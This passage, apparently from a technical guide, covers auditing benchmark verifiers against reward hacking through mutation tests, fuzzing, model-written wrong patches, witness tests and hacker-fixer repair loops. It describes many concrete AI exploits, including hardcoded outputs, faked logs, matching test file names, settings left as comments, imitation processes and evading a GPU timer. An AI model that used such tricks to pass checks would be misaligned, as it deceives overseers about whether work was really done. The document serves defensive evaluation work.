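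Mutation testing also can't reveal that a check is missing. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) examines a program that verifies packages of evidence files. Hill deleted, one at a time, the statements that make the program refuse a package, and the existing tests detected only 37 of 112 deletions. After Hill wrote more tests, they detected every deletion in an expanded set of 146 statements. An outside auditor then found that the verifier still accepted a package in which one file was only a link to a file stored elsewhere. Deleting statements could not have exposed this flaw, because the verifier had no statement that refused such links.

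### Faults that resemble what an agent would do

Auditors can narrow the gap by adding mutants that imitate reward hacks. Three types are especially useful, and the interval example has a version of each.

*Shortcuts* produce the expected output without doing the work. One example is the program with stored answers, which a test on randomly generated lists rejects. In the Java task described earlier, a shortcut mutant would pair a correct report with an unrepaired program.

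Li, Shi and colleagues build this test into every task in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026). Their agents see some of a scientific program's inputs and outputs and must write a program that behaves the same way on hidden inputs. Before releasing a task, the researchers submit three programs that only repeat outputs from the visible examples, and the verifier must reject all three.

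Mutants with *side effects* do the requested work but also change something else. In the interval task, a mutant could sort the original list instead of a copy. It returns the right answer and passes all five tests, although the instruction says to leave the list unchanged. To catch it, the verifier copies the list before the run and compares the two afterwards. For database tasks, useful mutants repeat a change, edit a neighbouring record or fill in an extra field.

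*Faked evidence* imitates the signs of a correct result without producing the result. An interval mutant could return an object whose equality check always returns true. The verifier can avoid this by having the submitted code write its answer as plain text and comparing that text in a separate process. For configuration tasks, the auditor can run the reference solution, then undo the change that matters and leave the log entries and marker files in place. In the virtual-display task, the machine would then have every record of a display driver but no working display.

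Auditors should report a separate score for each fault type, because many easy mutants can hide a serious gap. Abrich's AppWorld edits produced 183 wrong runs, not counting the unconfirmed passes. The verifiers rejected 177 of them, for a combined score of 97%, but missed 40% of the duplicates.

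## Searching for accepted wrong answers with fuzzers and language models

Mutants contain only the faults that somebody thought to plant in a correct solution. An auditor can also produce wrong answers from scratch and submit them to the verifier without running an agent in the environment. Ordinary programs can generate them for simple tasks, and language models can write them for harder ones.

### Fuzzing a verifier

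*Fuzzing* means feeding a program many awkward inputs and watching for failures. When the program is a verifier, the inputs are answers, and the most important failure is rewarding a wrong one. The auditor lists categories of wrong answer, and a script generates many examples of each, along with some correct answers in unusual formats. Each example is labeled as correct or incorrect.

Suppose the question is 17 + 25. Answers in one category might mention the right number and then reject it ("42 looks too low, so the answer is 43"). Answers in another might contain two contradictory final answers, and those in a third might be near misses such as 42.1. Correct answers in unusual formats could include "forty-two" and 84/2.

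The auditor then grades every answer with both the verifier under test and a stricter one. An answer that only the verifier under test accepts is probably a false accept, though the stricter one may be too strict. An answer that only the stricter one accepts is probably a false reject by the verifier under test. Reading these disagreements by category saves time, because the disagreements in a category often have a single cause. The labels help find errors that both verifiers make, which the comparison can't reveal.

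Ray applied this method to three deliberately faulty verifiers. Averaged over ten runs, they accepted 83.2% of wrong maths answers, 86.9% of wrong tool calls and 55.7% of wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none. Ray also added the strict checks one at a time, starting from slightly different rates:

| Verifier | Check added | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | None (takes the first number it finds) | 83.3% |
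| | Requires a marked final answer | 23.3% |
| | Rejects contradictory final answers | 23.3% |
| | Compares numbers precisely | 0% |
| Tool calls | None (looks only for the required fields) | 87.4% |
| | Checks the tool's name | 74.8% |
| | Checks the argument values | 37.4% |
| | Rejects extra fields | 24.8% |
| | Rejects duplicate fields | 12.4% |
| | Requires the exact format | 0% |
| Code | None (runs visible tests and accepts printed answers) | 55.0% |
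| | Checks returned values instead of printed text | 26.0% |
| | Adds hidden tests | 0% |

These are toy verifiers. Ray wrote the faults, the wrong answers and the strict checks, so the final rates of zero were almost guaranteed. The size of each drop doesn't mean much either. The tool-call fuzzer has eight categories of wrong answer, and all the tool-call rates are close to multiples of one eighth, which suggests that each check removed one or more whole categories. A different mix of categories would give different percentages for the same verifier, so reporting which categories pass is more useful than reporting an overall rate.

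Ray's tests of existing open-source tools are more informative. Math-Verify, which compares mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appears in a sentence but isn't marked as the final answer, so accepting them is an error only if the instructions require the final answer to be marked. A stricter checker built on SymPy, a Python algebra library, rejected all 60 wrong answers and accepted all 40 correct ones. But it could parse only 76 of the 100 answers, versus 90 for Math-Verify, so it may reject more correct answers in other formats.

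The validator jsonschema rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so the test didn't measure how well jsonschema checks their contents. A fuzzing log should record the reason for each rejection. Otherwise, a verifier that can't parse its input will appear to catch every wrong answer.

### Having a model write the wrong answers

A fuzzer can reuse its categories across arithmetic questions, but a wrong patch has to fit a particular software bug, so Rajan's audit used a language model to write the patches. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed up to three per task and rated its confidence in each. Rajan ran the 127 patches with high ratings, and 25 passed. The original count was 14 out of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (95% interval roughly 18% to 42%), and the revised count was 11 (roughly 13% to 36%).

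Rajan also revised the R2E-Gym count from 4 of 16 tasks to between 2 and 4. On two of the four tasks, the attacker's descriptions of every passing patch match the original fix. Rajan had kept only excerpts of those patches and could no longer test them.

Rajan separates wrong patches from correct ones in two steps. A script first compares a patch's changed lines with those of the reference fix, ignoring spacing and comments. If they differ, a language model writes a program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which of them the bug report describes. The program runs twice on the reference fix, to discard inputs whose results vary between runs, and once on each patch.

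A patch can produce different results from the reference fix and still be correct. In one Django task, the reference fix returns an empty result for any empty collection of fields, while the attacker's patch does so only for an empty list. The bug report mentions only the list, so the patch arguably fixes the whole reported problem. Other patches are clearly wrong, such as one that looks for the names of two test functions among the running code and changes its behaviour only when it finds them.

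The same 25 patches therefore support three different counts. Of the 49 tasks, 11 accepted a patch that differs from the reference on some input, 8 accepted one that a reader labelled a hack, and 4 accepted one that differs on an input from the bug report. Stronger attackers raise the counts, but the gap between the loosest and strictest remains:

| Attacker | Tasks accepting a patch that differs on any input | Differs on an input from the bug report |
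|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

For a training set, the last column is the safer basis for discarding a task or calling it broken. The middle column is more useful for choosing where to add tests, since a patch that differs on an unusual input may still reveal a gap in the existing ones.

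Rajan later attacked newer benchmarks using Claude Sonnet 5.5, with one attempt that had access to the tests and one that didn't. An attack counted only if it passed the benchmark's tests but failed an extra test that the reference solution passed. This confirmed hacks on 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 from DeepSWE (a benchmark of coding tasks written from scratch) and 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1. The rate was highest on SWE-Bench Pro V2, even though its maintainers had just spent 404 engineer-hours on repairs. One passing patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests. On another 35 of the 100 tasks, a patch passed but the checks couldn't classify it, so the true figure for SWE-Bench Pro V2 may be higher.

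Mutation testing can find verifier flaws that attacks miss. Rajan also took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and corrupted them by simple rules, such as scaling the numbers or replacing them with missing values. Five verifiers accepted clearly wrong outputs, and the single-attempt attacks had failed against all five. A model looking for a shortcut has little reason to multiply a correct answer by 1.34, but a policy could drift towards that kind of error if the verifier accepts it.

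### Do models pass weakly tested tasks more often?

If weak tests let wrong patches through, coding models should score higher on tasks with weak tests. Rajan checked this in 134 public SWE-bench submissions by comparing each submission's pass rate on flagged tasks with its pass rate on other tasks of similar difficulty. With the original 14 flags, the pass rate on flagged tasks was 14.1 percentage points higher on average, and it was higher in 123 of the 134 submissions.

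All 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If a few of the flagged tasks happen to be easy, nearly every model will do well on them, and adding more models can't correct for this. An interval that treats the submissions as separate experiments is therefore much too narrow, because it leaves out the main source of uncertainty, which is the choice of tasks.

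To measure this uncertainty, the revised audit draws 2,000 random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty as the flagged tasks and computes the gap for each. Of these sets, 8% matched or exceeded the 14.1-point gap. Without the three tasks that had passed only with the original fix, the gap fell to 7.6 points, and 25% of random sets had a gap at least that large.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 28 tasks in its first run. The gap for those tasks was 28.6 points, and random sets of tasks almost never reached a gap that large. But an attacker can only flag a task if it can write a patch that passes, and those tasks are probably easier for other models too. Flagging all 32 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 passed by any means, including correct fixes, gives a gap of 27.1 points, so most of the gap comes from how easy the tasks are to pass.

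To isolate the effect of weak tests, Rajan compared hackable tasks with random sets that contained equally many tasks the attacker could pass. With one run's flags, random sets reached the gap 9% of the time. With tasks that were hackable in at least two of three runs, they reached it 1.4% of the time. This is some evidence that weak tests raise pass rates, but it is limited because 35 of the 39 tasks that the attacker could pass in some run were also hackable in some run. Because of this overlap, a correlation with leaderboard scores can't show that an audit flagged the right tasks, so an auditor has to check the patches themselves.

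### Adding a test for each accepted wrong answer

Once an auditor has a wrong patch that passes, the obvious repair is a new test that rejects it. Running that test on the reference solution and on the wrong patch gives four possible results:

| Reference solution | Wrong patch | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The test is a candidate for the verifier |
| Passes | Passes | The test doesn't close the gap |
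| Fails | Fails | The test rejects correct work too |
| Fails | Passes | The test rewards the wrong behaviour |

Most of the tests that a model wrote for Rajan failed on the reference fix, so they belong in the last two rows.

The language-model judge that had approved some of these tests read each one alongside a wrong patch and decided whether it would block the patch. Across four versions of the repair process, Rajan could check 61 of the judge's approvals by running the tests, and only 31 were right. In 14 cases the test failed on the reference fix, and in the other 16 it passed on both the reference fix and the wrong patch. Discarding tests that fail on the reference fix removes only the first kind of error. In the three versions that did this, 26 of 42 approvals were right.

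The effect on whole tasks was worse, because a task counts as repaired only if the new tests block every known wrong patch. In the version without the reference check, the judge reported 7 of 8 hackable tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The first version of the audit had reported 9 of 11 repairs based on such verdicts.

Two mistakes in the auditing software also went unnoticed until Rajan ran everything. A later experiment had overwritten the file of wrong patches, so in three of the four versions, 19 of the 20 patches the model wrote tests against were not the ones that had passed. A script for applying patches silently dropped any part that didn't fit, then ran the tests on what remained. Auditing software should stop with an error in both situations.

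The repairs became more reliable with these checks in place. Rajan's later scan of the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B confirmed 324 wrong fixes, and 290 of them now have a test that passes on the reference and fails on the wrong fix. Only models judged which fixes were wrong, so some of the 290 tests may enforce behaviour that the task doesn't require.

A new test may still have that problem even if the reference solution passes it, so an auditor should also run each new test on a second correct solution. A thorough repair also includes replaying known attacks and having a fresh agent solve the task.

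### Writing tests before any submission exists

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the whole of SWE-bench Verified instead of repairing one gap at a time. First, a model writes tests for the code around the reference fix, including lines that the existing tests never run. Then a model writes plausible but wrong versions of the fix, much like mutants, and a test to catch each version that still passes the tests. Three models vote on whether each version is really wrong. If a version they consider correct fails a test, another model loosens that test.

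The new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. They rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (19.8%) from 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The wrong versions contributed more than the extra coverage. A first batch of generated tests rejected previously accepted patches on 190 tasks. Covering more lines raised this to 198, and adding the wrong versions raised it to 251.

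Yu and colleagues' conclusion that one in five accepted patches was incorrect depends on the new tests being fair. Inspecting the tests by hand, they found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests that required details particular to the reference fix, even though the process includes a step meant to remove such tests. They corrected these tests by hand and kept the tasks in the total. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683.

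In the paper's leading example, it is hard to say whether 25 accepted patches are wrong or merely less cautious than the reference fix. The issue, as summarised in the paper, is a request for Django to pass a database password to another program in a new way. The reference fix converts the password to text first, but the 25 patches don't, so they fail a new test with a numeric password. A careful engineer might well include the conversion, but the summary doesn't mention numeric passwords.

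Programming contests avoid part of this problem because a new test is usually a new input, and a known correct program supplies the expected output. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes an automated system that searches for inputs on which an accepted but faulty contest program fails. Contestants call such an input a hack, which is almost the opposite of a reward hack. A step called Self-Hacking also looks for flaws in the programs that judge the contests. With the extra inputs and corrected judging, the system's problem set reportedly rejects a higher share of wrong programs than existing benchmarks do. That measure doesn't count correct programs that are wrongly rejected, so the share of correct programs that still pass should also be reported.

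### Writing tests for each submission

Yu and colleagues wrote their tests without looking at any agent's patch, so they had to guess where agents would go wrong. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, instead start from patches that have already passed. For each patch, a model breaks the instruction into separate requirements, notes which ones the existing tests cover and looks for requirements that the patch may violate. It then writes tests for them. A test counts against the patch, as a *witness*, if it meets three conditions:

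- It checks something that the instruction requires.
- It passes on the reference solution.
- It fails on the patch.

The first condition is meant to exclude accidental details of the reference, and the second catches tests with mistaken expectations. A separate reviewing model judges the first condition from the instruction alone, without inferring requirements from the reference.

A patch for Navidrome, a music server, shows how large the gaps in a verifier can be. The task was to add a database column for the locations of album artwork. The patch added the field to the program but never created the column, so the server couldn't save the locations. It still passed because the verifier's only test checked whether a folder scan found an image file. Existing tests in the project would have exposed the missing column, but the benchmark doesn't run them. Running a project's full test suite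 on a sample of passing solutions takes little effort and can reveal similar faults.

In another task, for the website Open Library, the program had to count notes that it couldn't move because of a conflict. The test contained exactly one conflict, and the patch always returned 1 as the count. A test with two conflicts catches this patch, but isolation would not have stopped it, because it didn't touch the tests or the grading software.

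Yao and colleagues applied this method to 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks and rejected 1,545 (34.4%). The rejection rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written specifically to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from pull requests. The rate was 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, but that figure covers only 28 runs on two tasks.

Auditing every run is expensive. A cheaper version uses some tests written in advance for each task, audits up to three randomly chosen passes, and runs any resulting witnesses on all the other passes. On three of the benchmarks, this version cost $4,037, or about $32 per task, and found 72.4% of the runs that the full audit rejected. The reported 84.6% saving implies that the full audit cost about $9 per run. A training project that produces thousands of passes would probably have to sample them, add the witnesses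 to the verifier, and sample again.

The cheaper version is less accurate. The full audit rejected only about half of the runs that the cheaper version rejected. A witness that seems fair for one patch can penalise other patches for a choice that the instruction leaves open, and the cheaper version doesn't review each new rejection.

Yao and colleagues also ran Yu and colleagues' method on the same runs. It found 9.9% of the runs that the full audit had rejected, with precision similar to the cheaper version's. Since the full audit is Yao and colleagues' own method, this comparison partly measures how closely each alternative agrees with it. A fairer comparison is to turn off the random audits and keep only the tests written in advance, which found just 13.4%. So looking at real submissions seems to account for most of the difference.

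### Why two audits of DeepSWE disagree

Rajan also examined passing patches on DeepSWE from the five highest-scoring models whose patches were available to download, and confirmed only 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) as wrong, while Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5%. The audits cover different versions of the benchmark and different runs, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The steps in Rajan's audit suggest a better explanation, which is that the two audits may well find similar numbers of differences but differ in which ones they treat as important. Of the 1,344 patches, 542 (40%) gave a different result from the reference on a requirement stated in the instruction, which is close to Yao and colleagues' figure. Two models screened these 542 patches and both flagged 47 as wrong. A stricter review by a model confirmed 12 of the 47, called 20 harmless and left 15 undecided.

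Running code can show that a patch and a reference behave differently, but not which behaviour the instruction requires. In both audits, language models decided that. Rajan calls the 0.9% a lower bound because a patch had to pass several reviews to count. The 43.5% probably overestimates the share of patches that a person would call wrong, but the only way to find out would be to check a random sample by hand.

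The reference fix can also be wrong. Among the trained patches that Rajan's reviewers called harmless, 15 followed the written issue more closely than the reference fix did. Both audits check new tests against the reference fix, so they will discard valid tests for any requirement it omits.

Vague instructions account for some of the disagreement. When a requirement is only implied, Yao and colleagues check how many models met it without being told. If most models skip it in most of their passing runs, Yao and colleagues attribute this to the instruction and don't reject a patch for skipping it. This rule flagged 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. The researchers acknowledge that it is imperfect, because models may also skip a clear requirement that no test checks.

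One of those tasks concerns a log viewer that can scroll automatically to the newest entry. The instruction requires a flag called is_following_end but doesn't define it. The flag could mean that the view is at the end, or that the view is at the end and automatic scrolling is on. These readings differ only when automatic scrolling is off, and the existing tests don't cover that difference. The reference requires both conditions, while all 30 audited runs require only the first. If the witness test were added to the verifier, it would falsely reject 30 reasonable solutions. Adding a sentence to the instruction to define the flag would make the test fair.

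## Attacking the tasks with agents and repairing what they find

An auditor can put an agent in the workspace and ask it to earn the reward without doing the task. This can uncover exploits that depend on the workspace, such as replacing a system tool or leaving a process running, which a model that only writes answers can't find. The auditor can then repair the flaws that successful attacks expose and run more attacks to test the repairs.

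### Asking for a hack and checking the result

The attacking agent receives the ordinary instruction and is also told to cheat. Zhong and colleagues told it to exploit the verification system and added that a legitimate solution would not count. In a later version of the same project, Zeng and colleagues described the job as an authorised audit. They told the agent to rerun each exploit to confirm that it worked, and to stop and report failure if it found none.

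Agents told to cheat often do the task anyway. The table gives the results of the 6,289 attacks in Terminal Wrench, the collection that Bercovich and colleagues published:

| Attacking model | Hacks | Honest solutions | No reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,119 | 1,027 | 316 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,495 | 38 | 630 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,018 | 151 | 495 |

Nearly half of the passes by Claude Opus 4.6 were honest solutions. Counting every pass as a hack would have overstated the number of hacks by a third. An honest solution also uses up an attempt without showing whether an exploit exists.

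A language-model judge separates hacks from honest solutions by reading the trajectory, the reward and the verifier's output. Zeng and colleagues' judge also records whether the verifier blocked a real exploit, whether the attacker ran out of time, and whether the instruction and workspace made the task possible. To help whoever writes the repair get started, it describes the exploit in one sentence and lists up to five steps that reveal it.

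The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks in which the judge had reported at least one hack, and found no honest solutions among the reported hacks. This is good evidence that the judge rarely labels honest solutions as hacks. It doesn't show how often the judge labels hacks as honest solutions, because the check covered only tasks with a reported hack.

### The audit of 1,860 tasks

The attacks came from an audit of five collections of terminal tasks, mostly SETA and several versions of Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark for command-line agents. The three models attacked blind. Bercovich and colleagues ran over 40,000 attempts, about 20 per task, and found 395 tasks with at least one apparent hack. Attacking those tasks again produced 3,632 confirmed hack trajectories.

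Zeng and colleagues count 409 hackable tasks in this audit, or 22% of the total. Of these, 238 come from SETA and 171 from the other collections. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they count 47 of 89 tasks (53%) as hackable.

The number of hackable tasks is uncertain. Terminal Wrench, published in April 2026, lists 331 tasks, including 14 from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Zhong and colleagues' June version lists 323, including 13 from Terminal-Bench 2.0. All three papers report the same 3,632 hack trajectories, so the later increase doesn't seem to come from additional successful attacks. Nearly all of the increase is outside SETA. A cautious estimate is that these models could cheat on between 15% and 53% of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

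Most of the hacks left the grading software alone. Bercovich and colleagues classed 2,243 of the 3,632 as hollow implementations, which pass the tests but contain no real logic, and 1,071 as faked outputs. Only 428 replaced or altered system tools or libraries. (A run can belong to several categories.)

In one task, the agent had to write a script that diagnoses disks from their health data. The script it submitted ignored the data and looked for words such as "failing" in the names of the test files. A verifier that gives its files neutral names would catch this. In another task, the agent had to make a service wait for its data disk before starting. It added the required setting as a comment, which has no effect. The verifier searched for the setting's text and found it in the comment. Querying the running system for the service's dependencies would be a better check.

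### From an attack to a repair

Because blocking one exploit often leaves others open, as in the virtual-display task, Zhong and colleagues repeat the attack after every repair, in what they call a *hacker-fixer loop*. Zeng and colleagues' version has six steps:

1. **Separate.** Move grading to a fresh machine that receives only the files in the output specification. A solver with access to the reference solution confirms that an agent can still complete the task.
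2. **Attack.** A hacker agent reads the current verifier and makes up to three attempts to cheat, learning from its failures. A judge checks any attempt that earns the reward.
3. **Patch.** A fixer agent reads about the hack and some known legitimate solutions, then changes the workspace, the verifier or the output specification. It can't change the instruction.
4. **Review.** Another model compares the task before and after the patch. It rejects patches that weaken a check without replacing it, hide the tests or change what counts as finishing the task.
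5. **Replay.** All the known legitimate solutions run again, and every one must pass.
6. **Solve afresh.** A new solver attempts the task from the instruction alone, without seeing the verifier or the reference solution. If its solution passes, it joins the collection for future replays.

If a patch fails any of the last three steps, the fixer receives the reason and tries again, and the task stays unchanged. If the patch succeeds, the hacker attacks the new version. The loop runs for at most 15 rounds.

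One SETA task shows how the attacks change. The agent has to repair a program that manages worker processes. When the program receives a stop signal, it should pass it to the workers, give them time to finish, and then force any that ignore the signal to stop. The original verifier checked log files for evidence of this behavior.

| What the hack did | What the repair added |
|---|---|
| Wrote the expected log entries | Observes when the processes actually end |
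| Changed the worker that should ignore the signal so that it obeyed | Checks that this worker stays alive until just before the deadline |
| Started other processes that looked like the workers | Checks how each worker starts, handles signals and cleans up |
| Created new workers that imitated the tested behaviour | Runs the program from an account that can't alter the original workers |

The loop stopped after the fourth repair, when three more attacks failed. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model not used in the loop, had beaten the separated version in all three attacks when it could see the verifier's code. All three of its attacks on the repaired version failed, while its three honest attempts still passed.

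The last repair removed a permission from the submitted program, whereas the earlier ones added checks for particular imitations. Restricting the account first would probably have blocked the altered worker too, so a fixer should look for permissions to remove before adding another test.

### How much the loop helped

On Terminal-Bench and SETA, the hacker and fixer were both GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than those used for the final tests. This matters because the policy in training may become more capable than the model that audited its tasks. The table shows Opus 5's results as percentages of its attempts on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks and 155 SETA tasks. Opus 5 attempted each task three times in each condition.

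| Opus 5's attempts | Terminal-Bench: original | Separated | After loop | SETA: original | Separated | After loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 95.3 | 96.3 | 90.3 |
| Blind attack | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 | 90.1 | 62.8 | 35.1 |
| Attack with hints about known exploits | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 | 98.7 | 39.1 | 15.9 |
| Attack with the verifier visible | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 | 98.9 | 95.1 | 74.2 |

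The first row is the *benign solve rate*, the share of ordinary attempts that pass. The other rows are *attack success rates*, which give the share of attempts that earned the reward and that a judge called hacks.

Separation more than halved the success of blind attacks on Terminal-Bench. It worked even better against the hinted attacks, because the hints describe ways to replace the tools that run the tests or to overwrite the result. But it made little difference when Opus 5 could read the verifier, because the model could then target what the tests failed to check.

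The loop works well only when the verifier runs outside the agent's environment. When Zeng and colleagues ran it with the verifier still on the agent's machine, blind attacks on Terminal-Bench succeeded in 33.3% of attempts, hinted attacks in 82.0% and attacks with the verifier visible in 92.8%. Fifteen rounds of patching couldn't protect tests that ran on a machine the attacker controlled. Wang and colleagues had also found earlier that patches to benchmarks tended to fail where the agent and grader shared an environment. But on four benchmarks without such basic design flaws, repeated rounds with their BenchJack tool cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly all to under 10%, as measured by BenchJack's own attacks.

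Opus 5's blind attacks on the finished tasks also succeeded about twice as often as usual (25.8%) when the weaker hacker could not read the verifier during the loop. The success rate was similar (24.2%) when the fixer could not change the output specification.

Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks before making a single repair. With the same validation steps, attacks with the verifier visible still succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the full loop. On a task to fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, the single repair left the tests relying on a comparison function that submitted code could alter. The loop found this weakness by attacking its own earlier repair. Part of the loop's advantage may come from spending more, since it cost about six times as much.

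On 53 KernelBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra was both hacker and fixer, and it was also weaker than the models used for the final tests. Separation, which here included a timer outside the process that runs the submitted code, was enough to cut Opus 5's success rate in blind attacks from 93.1% to 3.1%. The loop reduced it to zero, but attacks still succeeded 81.1% of the time when the verifier was visible.

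### Repairs that reject correct work

A fixer can stop every attack by making a verifier that rejects every solution. Zhong and colleagues nearly did this by accident on KernelBench, where they checked repairs only against the reference solution. The task instructions recommend a standard function for adding custom GPU code, but the reference solution doesn't use it. When the fixer disabled something the function needs, the check missed the problem because the reference solution still passed.

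By the eighth round, no attack in the test collection succeeded, but no honest attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7 did either. In a later round, a fixer happened to test the function and corrected the problem, but the faulty restriction returned in the next rounds, copied from other tasks through a shared pool of repairs. When the researchers relaxed the two excessive restrictions, the solve rates for honest attempts rose to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus. The attack success rate stayed at zero, so the restrictions had added no measurable protection.

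The shared pool otherwise saved a lot of work, because all KernelBench tasks use the same grading software. The final verifier for one task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own fixer. Sharing repairs makes sense when tasks use the same grading software, provided the imported repairs are tested on each task's own legitimate solutions.

For Terminal-Bench, Zhong and colleagues used a fresh solver to check the repairs, but they didn't replay known solutions or review the patches. The success rate of blind attacks fell from 39.2% to 16.7% over 77 tasks, while the benign solve rate fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, an agent has to debug a program that fits a logistic regression model to data. The repaired verifier compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. This blocked programs that only appeared to finish, but also rejected solutions that used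 a legitimate variant of the method.

Zeng and colleagues tested each safeguard by removing it. With all three validation steps (review, replay and the fresh solve) removed, Opus 5's benign solve rate on Terminal-Bench fell to 71.2%. Most of the drop had occurred by the second round. The success rate of attacks with the verifier visible also fell, to 57.5%, so an attack success rate means little without the benign solve rate.

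Removing only one validation step did much less harm. The benign rate was 91.2% with the full loop, 87.6% without replay, 91.5% without the fresh solver, and 93.5% without patch review. The steps apparently catch many of the same bad patches. The fresh solver did catch the missing file in the image-classification task, which none of the replayed solutions had revealed, but the averages don't show that it protects legitimate solutions overall. If an auditor can run only one of these steps, the evidence best supports replay.

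A repair can also create new openings for attack. In one comparison by Zhong and colleagues, where the hacker worked blind and the tasks shared repairs, the success rate of hinted attacks rose from 42.9% before hardening to 50.7% after. The researchers think the repairs added scripts that those attacks could hijack. Old exploits, like legitimate solutions, therefore need to be replayed after each repair.

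### How far to trust the figures

GPT-5.6 Sol judged all the attacks in Zeng and colleagues' final tests, including its own. If hacks against repaired verifiers are subtler, the judge may miss more of them, making the repairs look more effective than they are. Inside the loop, the judge sees only a summary of the attack and the end of the verifier's output, not the full trajectory. For coding tasks, running the patches alongside the reference fix, as Rajan did, is a more reliable check.

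The benign solve rates have the opposite weakness. Nobody judged those runs, so if an agent was asked to solve a task normally but cheated, its pass still counts as legitimate. Some of the benign passes lost after hardening could therefore be hacks that the new verifier correctly rejects.

The small drop on Terminal-Bench is also uncertain. With 306 attempts in each condition, the fall from 93.1% to 91.2% is six fewer passes, which could easily be chance, but the data are compatible with a real loss of around six percentage points. The drop on SETA is clearer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fell from 92.5% to 84.5%, lost more there than Opus 5. SETA's automatically built tasks are the closest of the three collections to an ordinary training set, so a builder should expect losses more like these.

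The choice of tasks probably makes the loop look easier to use than it is. The Terminal-Bench tasks all had legitimate solutions to replay, and Luna could both solve and hack them. The SETA tasks came from the 241 already in Terminal Wrench, and 86 of those failed the initial checks and were dropped. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the loop would perform on tasks too hard for the model doing the repairs, which are also the tasks where a policy is most likely to learn a hack.

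An attack success rate of 63.1% is still high. When Opus 5 could read the verifier, it beat 71.6% of the repaired Terminal-Bench tasks at least once in three attempts. A policy in training usually can't read the verifier, so the blind rate of 12.1% is more relevant. But that average is misleading because all 37 successful blind attacks were on 18 of the 102 tasks, where about two thirds of attempts succeeded. Removing those 18 tasks from a training set would do more good than further small reductions in the average.

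Zeng and colleagues didn't train a policy on the repaired tasks, so nobody knows how much the loop reduces reward hacking in training. Other evidence on stronger tests is mixed. Rajan cites one project that reported training gains after strengthening the tests in three sets of coding tasks. Rajan also cites an experiment on short Python problems in which weak tests changed the final score by only 0.20 points.

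### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack shows that one model didn't find a working exploit within its limits. The model may have tried a real exploit that the verifier blocked, run out of time, solved the task honestly, or given up. Only a blocked exploit is direct evidence that a check works, so the log should record the reason for each failure.

A few failures are weak evidence, even if they are genuine. By the same calculation as for rejected wrong solutions, three failures rule out only success rates above 63%, with 95% confidence. Ten rule out rates above 26%, and 30 rule out rates above about 10%. These limits apply only to the same model with the same prompt and information.

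Zeng and colleagues' loop stops when all three attacks in a round fail, provided it has accepted at least one repair and no earlier attack on the current version earned the reward. Because the loop checks this rule every round, it is likely to stop by chance while the task can still be hacked. If 30% of attacks succeed and none of the repairs helps, all three attacks fail in 34% of rounds, so the chance of stopping within five rounds of the first repair is 1 − 0.657^5, or about 88%.

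The same problem occurred in a KernelBench task where the agent had to write a faster GPU program for averaging numbers. After five accepted repairs, three attacks failed and the loop labelled the task "robust". Opus 5 then found another exploit, which was to move the calculation to the CPU, where the GPU timer didn't count it. Measuring total elapsed time as well would expose this.

Attacks can also miss defects that have nothing to do with cheating. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re used automated checks and a language-model judge to look for faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including problems with instructions and changes in outside software. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks and released the fixes as version 2.1. But version 2.1 fixes none of the four wrong passes that Rajan found on Terminal-Bench 2, so a maintenance review doesn't replace an attack.

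### Setting a budget and a stopping rule

Hardening a task is fairly cheap. Zeng and colleagues estimate an average cost per task of $1.45 for Terminal-Bench, $1.65 for SETA and $4.42 for KernelBench, excluding some costs such as judging and patch review. At the SETA price, hardening 10,000 tasks would cost about $16,500 plus the excluded costs.

Most of the improvement against blind attacks came in the first five rounds. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5's success rate fell from 30.1% after separation to 18.3% after two rounds and 13.1% after five. The next ten rounds lowered it only to 12.1%, or three fewer successful attempts. When the attacker could see the verifier, the success rate kept falling, from 72.9% after five rounds to 63.1% after fifteen. Five rounds are therefore a reasonable default for a large training set, with more for tasks that the policy will see often.

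An auditor could divide the work as follows:

- Attack a few tasks from each group that shares grading software, and repair the shared software before anything else.
- Give every task at least three attempts by a model that can read the verifier. Repeat attempts that ended in a crash, a timeout or an honest solution.
- Run the repair loop on tasks with confirmed hacks. Treat three failed attacks as a reason to stop repairing, without counting the task as safe.
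- Freeze the repaired tasks and attack them again with a different model, preferably a stronger one. Choose the number of attempts beforehand. Thirty per task is affordable for a random sample, even if it is too many for the whole set.
- Compare benign solve rates before and after, using several models, and read some of the runs that no longer pass.

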